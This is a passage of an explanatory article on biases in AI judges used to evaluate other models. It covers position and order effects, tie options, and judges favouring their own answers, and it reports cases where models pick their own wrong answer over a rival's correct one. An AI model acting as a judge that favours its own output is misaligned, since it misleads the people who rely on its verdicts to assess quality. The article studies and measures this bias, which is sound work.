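Zarei and colleagues ran swap tests on their news summaries after equalising the lengths. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, first with the article before the summaries and then after them. The judges had to pick a winner. The table shows how often each one picked the same slot twice.

| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Article last: first slot twice | Article last: second slot twice |
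|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The total reversal rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. If one summary in each pair was better than the other, at least 26% of DeepSeek's verdicts in that layout were wrong.

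In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, though in one case by only a point. Three of the four judges switched which slot they favoured when the article moved, so the preference depends on both the judge and the prompt. The switch also makes it hard to defend the preference as a belief about quality, since moving the article gives no reason to think the summary beside it is better.

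Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judge falls back on position when it finds little difference in quality. If so, reversals should occur mainly on pairs of very similar summaries. They measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the texts' meaning and by comparing who does what to whom in each text. The differences between reversed and consistent pairs were negligible, with averages of 0.876 and 0.868 on the first measure and 0.375 and 0.371 on the second.

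Their answer is that all the summaries were so similar that the judges had to rely on position throughout. Another of their results weakens this explanation. When three of the judges could declare a tie, the pairs they called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs on which they chose a winner both times. So the similarity measure could detect pairs that judges found equal, but it hardly distinguished the pairs on which they reversed their choice when the order changed.

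This does not refute the fallback account, because similarity is a poor measure of the difference in quality. Two summaries can share almost every word even though one contains a wrong key figure, and two very different summaries can be equally good. A constant lean also remains possible. A better test would put errors of known severity into one summary of each pair. A fallback should have no effect once the judge detects the error, while a constant lean would still reverse some verdicts when the error is small.

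The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were mostly coherent. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries for which a judge had a consistent winner in every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, in which the judge preferred one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of sets. The low rate doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, since a judge that always chose the longest summary would never produce a cycle either.

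### Differences between judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, found that most of its judges favoured the first position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen judges and found that position bias was common but not universal, and that its direction varied, so a preference for the first position is no longer a safe generalisation.

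Judges also differ in how strongly they lean toward one position. Liu and colleagues estimate that averaging the two orders preserves 93% of the median judge's discernment but only 54% of Llama-4-Scout's.

Reports on the same judge can conflict. GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the second slot in both layouts of the news-summary study, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that it favoured the first. In that study, two judges compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. With GPT-4o-mini, the answer labelled A, which the paper describes as the one presented first, won most of the trials on 72% of the questions. With GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 59%, and the excess over half could easily be chance.

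These percentages may not measure position. On half the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in at least 96% of trials. If "A" means whichever answer came first, the judge chose almost entirely by slot, favouring the first on some questions and the second on others, which would be very strange. If "A" means a particular answer, the consistency makes sense, but then the 72% measures a preference for certain answers rather than for a slot.

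Yagubyan also found that the judges picked winners when their separate scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10 on average. This is weaker evidence of arbitrary choice than it looks, because both sets of answers scored above 9, which left little room on the scale for a difference that a direct comparison might reveal.

### Allowing a tie

If judges often have to choose between equally good answers, it seems natural to let them declare a tie. Forced choices hide how often ties occur. Suppose 60 of 100 verdicts favour answer A. There may have been 60 real preferences for A and 40 for B, or 20 real preferences for A and 80 ties that the judge split evenly. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that no amount of forced-choice data can distinguish these cases.

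Offering an "Equal" option did not reliably help the judges of news summaries. When Zarei and colleagues added it to the instruction to choose the better summary, the judges' verdicts disagreed between the two orders more often in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's disagreement rate rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. The 39.2% included 12.8% of pairs where it picked the same slot twice and 26.4% where it called the summaries equal in one order and chose a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its disagreement rate still rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

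The option worked better when combined with reflection, in which the judge wrote an analysis of the summaries on four criteria (consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency) before comparing them on each one. The combination reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria with neither aid. But that baseline was less consistent than a single overall forced choice in seven of the eight cases. Compared with the overall forced choice, the combination reduced disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven cases and raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% in the eighth. This second comparison is rough because it sets verdicts on separate criteria against overall verdicts.

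Much of the improvement came from ties. With both aids, the judges called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner in 9% to 29%. With reflection but no "Equal" option, they named a consistent winner in 37% to 73%. A judge that always answered "Equal" would give the same answer in both orders but would be useless. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how many of the ties were correct.

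### Correct ties and lost distinctions

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion. One answer supported the conclusion fully but had no citations, while the other had citations but left out a step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a plain prompt, three commercial judges chose the complete answer at least 99.5% of the time.

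The researchers then made the prompt stricter to stop judges from rewarding the look of citations. One version told the judges to ignore citation formatting but to use completeness of support as a tiebreaker. GPT-5.5 still chose the complete answer 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 71.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 79%, with ties making up the rest. Those ties were mistakes under the prompt's tiebreaker rule. These two judges had lost some resolution, the ability to register a real but moderate difference.

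Under the strictest prompt, the three judges chose the complete answer only 2% to 15% of the time. This result counts less against them because the prompt told them to declare a tie whenever both final answers were equally correct, which removed completeness from the criterion.

On another 100 pairs, the better answer was only slightly more specific. At least one annotator called a tie on 96% of these, and the judges called a tie about 99% of the time under the version with the tiebreaker. A tie that matches human uncertainty is calibrated, and forcing a choice would only add noise. Calling a tie can be right on one set of pairs and a failure on another, so a tie rate is hard to interpret without knowing how different the answers were. Tests with obvious errors would not have exposed the problem, since the judges picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly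 wrong.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by having the judge first turn each answer into a uniform record of its claims, reasoning and missing support, and then compare the records. The commercial judges again preferred the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, at five to six times the cost. Since the records list missing support, the judge may be doing much of the assessment while it writes them.

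The same study used ties to check for a general preference for one position. Claude compared pairs of identical answers 1,200 times and DeepSeek did so 400 times, and both declared a tie every time. Order affected their verdicts when one answer in a pair displayed citations, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order effect depended on the citations. But a judge can recognise identical texts without assessing their quality, so a judge that favours one position could easily pass this check. The judges in the 2023 paper also declared ties on identical answers, yet most of them favoured the first position on other pairs. A better control would use two answers without citations that differ in wording but have equal merit.

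### When order is evidence

Everything so far assumes that the order is random, which isn't true of a ranked list. If a search engine has sorted documents by estimated relevance, a judge that can't fully assess them has some reason to prefer those ranked higher.

The logistic model shows how strong that preference should be. If $b \cdot d$ is the log odds that the judge's own reading supports, $g$ should equal the log of the prior odds, by Bayes' rule. For a list in which the higher item is better in 60% of pairs, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and $g$ should be about 0.4. The lean of 0.5 in the earlier example would be right if the first answer were better 62% of the time. The judge would need a reason to believe the list was ranked. A developer who wants an independent check on the ranking should shuffle the list or tell the judge to ignore the order.

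Judges that rate many items in one prompt are subject to another kind of order effect. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single pass, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Rejecting a weak proposal leaves slightly stronger ones in the pool, but with 30 proposals this can explain at most 3.4 points of the 6.4-point gap. In a statistical model that controlled for the quality of each proposal, an acceptance also made the next one less likely for all three judges. This behavior would be reasonable if the judge had a fixed number of grants to award, but not if it was assessing each proposal on its merits.

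Li and Ding show that random orders and averaging still identify the best proposal if it is far enough ahead. Comparisons between groups are less reliable because acceptance rates do not rise linearly with quality. Ignoring order effects, two proposals with a quality of 1 on the model's scale would each have a 73% chance of acceptance. Two with qualities of 0 and 2 have the same average quality, but their chances are 50% and 88%, an average of 69%. Collecting more verdicts will not close this gap, which is misleading when comparing the groups' average quality but not when estimating how many proposals from each would pass.

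## A judge's preference for its own answers: separating quality from favour

An answer's authorship usually carries information about its quality, unlike its position when the order is random. A strong model writes better answers than most of its rivals, so a judge that ranks its own answers first may be right. To check whether it is, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the judge.

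In this invented example, three judges each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's, and an answer key settles which is better.

| Judge | Own answer better | Judge chose own | Own answer worse | Judge chose own | Own win rate | Excess over true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 65 | 30 | 5 | 70% | 0 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 70% | +20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 50% | +30 |

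The win rate alone makes A and B look equally self-serving. The answer key shows that A's 70% matches the quality of its answers, while B gives itself 20 more wins than its answers earned. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) calculates this excess as unearned credit (wins the judge gives its own worse answers) minus unrecognised merit (its own better answers that it passes over). B's excess is 25 − 5 = 20 and A's is 5 − 5 = 0, so a judge with no excess can still make mistakes that cancel out.

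Judge C has the largest excess of wins for its own answers, but it chooses at random. Its answers are usually worse than the alternatives, so choosing at random gives them more wins than their quality merits, and would do the same for any other weak model's answers.

### Questions with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines self-preference on mathematics problems (MATH500), factual multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks whose solutions a computer can test (MBPP+). Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters each judged their own answers against those of the same seven rivals. The judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Self-preference counts as legitimate when the judge's own answer is right and the rival's is wrong, and as harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong and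 the rival's is right.

Most self-preference in the strong models was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B chose its own answer on MATH500 and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct about 97% of the time. On the other two tasks, the figure was 81% to 89%. Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82) and also judged more accurately.

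The strong models did worse on the pairs where they were wrong and the rival was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of these pairs on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, compared with 58% and 54% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Chen, Wei and colleagues also compare the larger model's rates with how often it chose its own answer across all pairs, which was 55% on MATH500 and 52% on MMLU. That comparison is less informative, because in many of those pairs both answers were right and the correct verdict was a tie.

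Strength doesn't explain everything, since Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answer in only 34% of such pairs on MATH500. The 86% is also an unweighted average across seven rival models. Qwen2.5-72B's rate was 100% against five of them and about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

A judge can have a high harmful rate without favouring itself. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own MATH500 answers with Mistral-7B's, it picked the right answer in 98.8% of the pairs where exactly one was right, but it chose its own answer in every pair where only Mistral-7B's was right. A judge that relies on its own solution will do very well against a weak rival and fail exactly where that solution is wrong. If it marks answers by solving the problem again, it will probably repeat its mistake and accept any answer with the same mistake, whichever model wrote it.

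### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, leaving the rival's right answer in place. Their measure of self-preference is

$$P(\text{judge chooses its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge chooses another model's wrong answer}).$$

Judge C would score zero. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the older methods, and the results of about half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. The table gives some of the results. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and other models decided which answer to each was worse.

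| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing own wrong or worse answer | Excess over other models' (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 |

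Several of the larger models still show a sizeable remainder, though the MATH500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 mistakes. Part of the remainder could come from the judge repeating the error it made when answering. Another model's answer is often wrong in a different way, and the judge may spot that mistake more easily than its own.

A further check used only control answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's own answer. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Llama-3.3-70B still preferred its own version by 13 percentage points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8, all at least three standard errors above zero. The other eight judges showed no such preference. This is the best evidence of real favour in any of these studies, because the two answers differed only in their reasoning and wording. But a large model may have argued more clearly for the wrong result,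 and the judge may have preferred its answer for that clarity.

The control also casts doubt on reasoning before the verdict as a remedy, because reasoning can make a judge more accurate without making it more impartial. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it lowered the harmful rate of Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500 from 71% to 56%, and that a related model trained for long reasoning had a rate of 35%. But when Roytburg and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B reason first on the same task, its excess over the control was +18.4 points, compared with −2.8 without reasoning.

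### Other models as the gold standard

Most requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold" judgments from three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). It takes the win rate a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate the gold judges give them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

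By this measure, larger models looked much fairer. Qwen2.5-0.5B had an excess of 41.7 points, Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1 and Qwen2.5-32B only 2.6. But in the experiment with the control, the smallest model behaved like Judge C, choosing its own and other models' losing answers equally often, about half the time. The 14B and 32B models chose their own losing answers 9 and 12 points more often than other models'. The two methods therefore rank the smallest model and the larger two in opposite order, because subtraction counts a weak judge's guesses as self-preference and lets a better judge's errors cancel out.

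Subtraction also assumes that the gold judges have no leanings, or that their leanings cancel out. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the gold judgments with human ones on 100 requests. The win rates were close, 66% and 63%, but the gold and human judgments agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. An excess of two or three points could easily come from errors in the gold standard. And if all language models favour the same style of writing, the gold judges share the judge's preference and subtraction hides it.

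In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for quality by comparing answers of equal merit. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. They then recorded how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted a baseline measured on equal pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, an excess of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against 42%, a deficit of 23 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

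The baseline does less to remove a judge's general stylistic preferences than Yang and colleagues intend. The definition includes every baseline pair twice, with each answer as the target in turn, so a preference for bullet points helps one target exactly as much as it hurts the other. A judge that prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers would still appear to favour itself.

The method also depends heavily on the two scoring models, whose scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for counting two answers as equal. If both underrate LongCat's answers, the rivals they score as equal are actually worse, and LongCat is right to prefer its own. Claude's deficit could likewise mean that the scoring models overrate Claude's answers. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of the classifications on deliberately hard cases, which is a good result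 overall, but the scoring models could still be consistently wrong about one model.

Yang and colleagues had four judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the verdict. This reduced the judges' measured bias by an average of 31.5%. LongCat's fell by 70%, and the other three judges' fell by about 19% on average. Whether the new verdicts are better depends on whether the answers in each pair were equal in quality.

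### The same answer before eight judges

Another approach keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from US doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, without being shown which model wrote each one. They took the average rank an answer got from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank it got from the model that wrote it. Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

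For four of the judges, the table adds the average ranks implied by their win rates.

| Judge | Own win rate | Rank from itself | Rank from the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges also thought its answers the best of the eight. The difference between its ranking of itself and theirs is modest, partly because an answer that others rank second can rise only one place. Qwen 3.5 122B lost most of its own comparisons but still ranked itself higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them near the top, so comparing raw scores would not have revealed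 its self-preference.

Ansari and colleagues also repeated part of the test with the models' names visible. The average difference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Unlike the effects of the authorship labels described earlier, this preference remains when the names are hidden.

The gold standard here is the opinion of seven other models, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. A model with an unusual but sound idea of good medical advice would write answers that fit that idea and rank them highly, while the other models would rank them lower. The difference in rank shows that each judge places its own answers higher than the panel does, but a panel of models cannot establish that the judge is wrong.

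### Favouring familiar text

A judge might favour its own answers without recognising them. In an explanation that dates from 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. They measured predictability by perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right),$$

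where $p_i$ is the probability that the judge gives to the $i$-th of the text's $N$ tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text.

They first measured self-preference against human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other answer, a gap of 52 points. However, people had preferred GPT-4's answers in 88% of these pairs and GPT-4 chose them in 90%, so subtracting the human win rate would leave an excess of about 2 points. As with length, a judge that follows a usually correct rule when unsure will show a large gap of this kind.

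Wataoka and colleagues tested the explanation itself on six small open models from 2023. Four of them preferred predictable text more strongly than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not one of the answers was their own. Each model's own answers were also more predictable to it than other models' answers were. Together, these two tendencies would produce self-preference as a side effect. But the researchers could not test this on GPT-4, which had the largest measured bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

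The idea still appears in recent work. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges as effectively equating quality with likelihood, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) includes each judge's token likelihoods in its study of whether judges prefer models from their own family. Familiarity would also explain why hiding the names made so little difference in the medical study.

Predictability could be a sign of quality. A model assigns low probability to garbled sentences and to many false statements about subjects it has learned well. If predictable answers are right more often, a judge that cannot check an answer has some reason to prefer predictable ones.

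This defence is much weaker for the judge's own answers. A model writes by choosing words it finds probable, so its answers tend to look predictable to it even when they are wrong. Their predictability is still some evidence that they are right, since a model often assigns lower probability to its mistakes, but the likelihood ratio should be closer to 1. When a different model independently writes what the judge would have written, the agreement is better evidence. A judge that gives its own answers as much credit for being predictable as it gives other models' answers will overrate its own.

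One could test this on questions with an answer key by comparing the perplexity of right and wrong answers, separately for the judge's own answers and for other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues used open-ended conversations, where human votes are the only reference.

### Answer keys for other cues

Known right answers also help researchers test the effect of other cues, as in the earlier experiment with expert notes and judges that could check the work. To test for a preference for length, researchers could pad a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and see whether a judge prefers it to a short right one. They would not need human raters to decide whether two versions are equally good, but they would need a control like Roytburg and colleagues', since a judge may choose the wrong answer because it cannot do the mathematics.

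However, an answer key shows only whether an answer is correct. It can't be used to rank two correct answers or to assess clarity or tone. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to extend to open-ended tasks because they believe the causes lie in the models themselves, but the control results are a reason for caution. The control removed 99% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, compared with 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on a test of truthfulness, where other models had supplied the reference verdicts. Judges may favour themselves more on such tasks, or the reference verdicts may be less accurate, and it is hard to tell which without an answer key.
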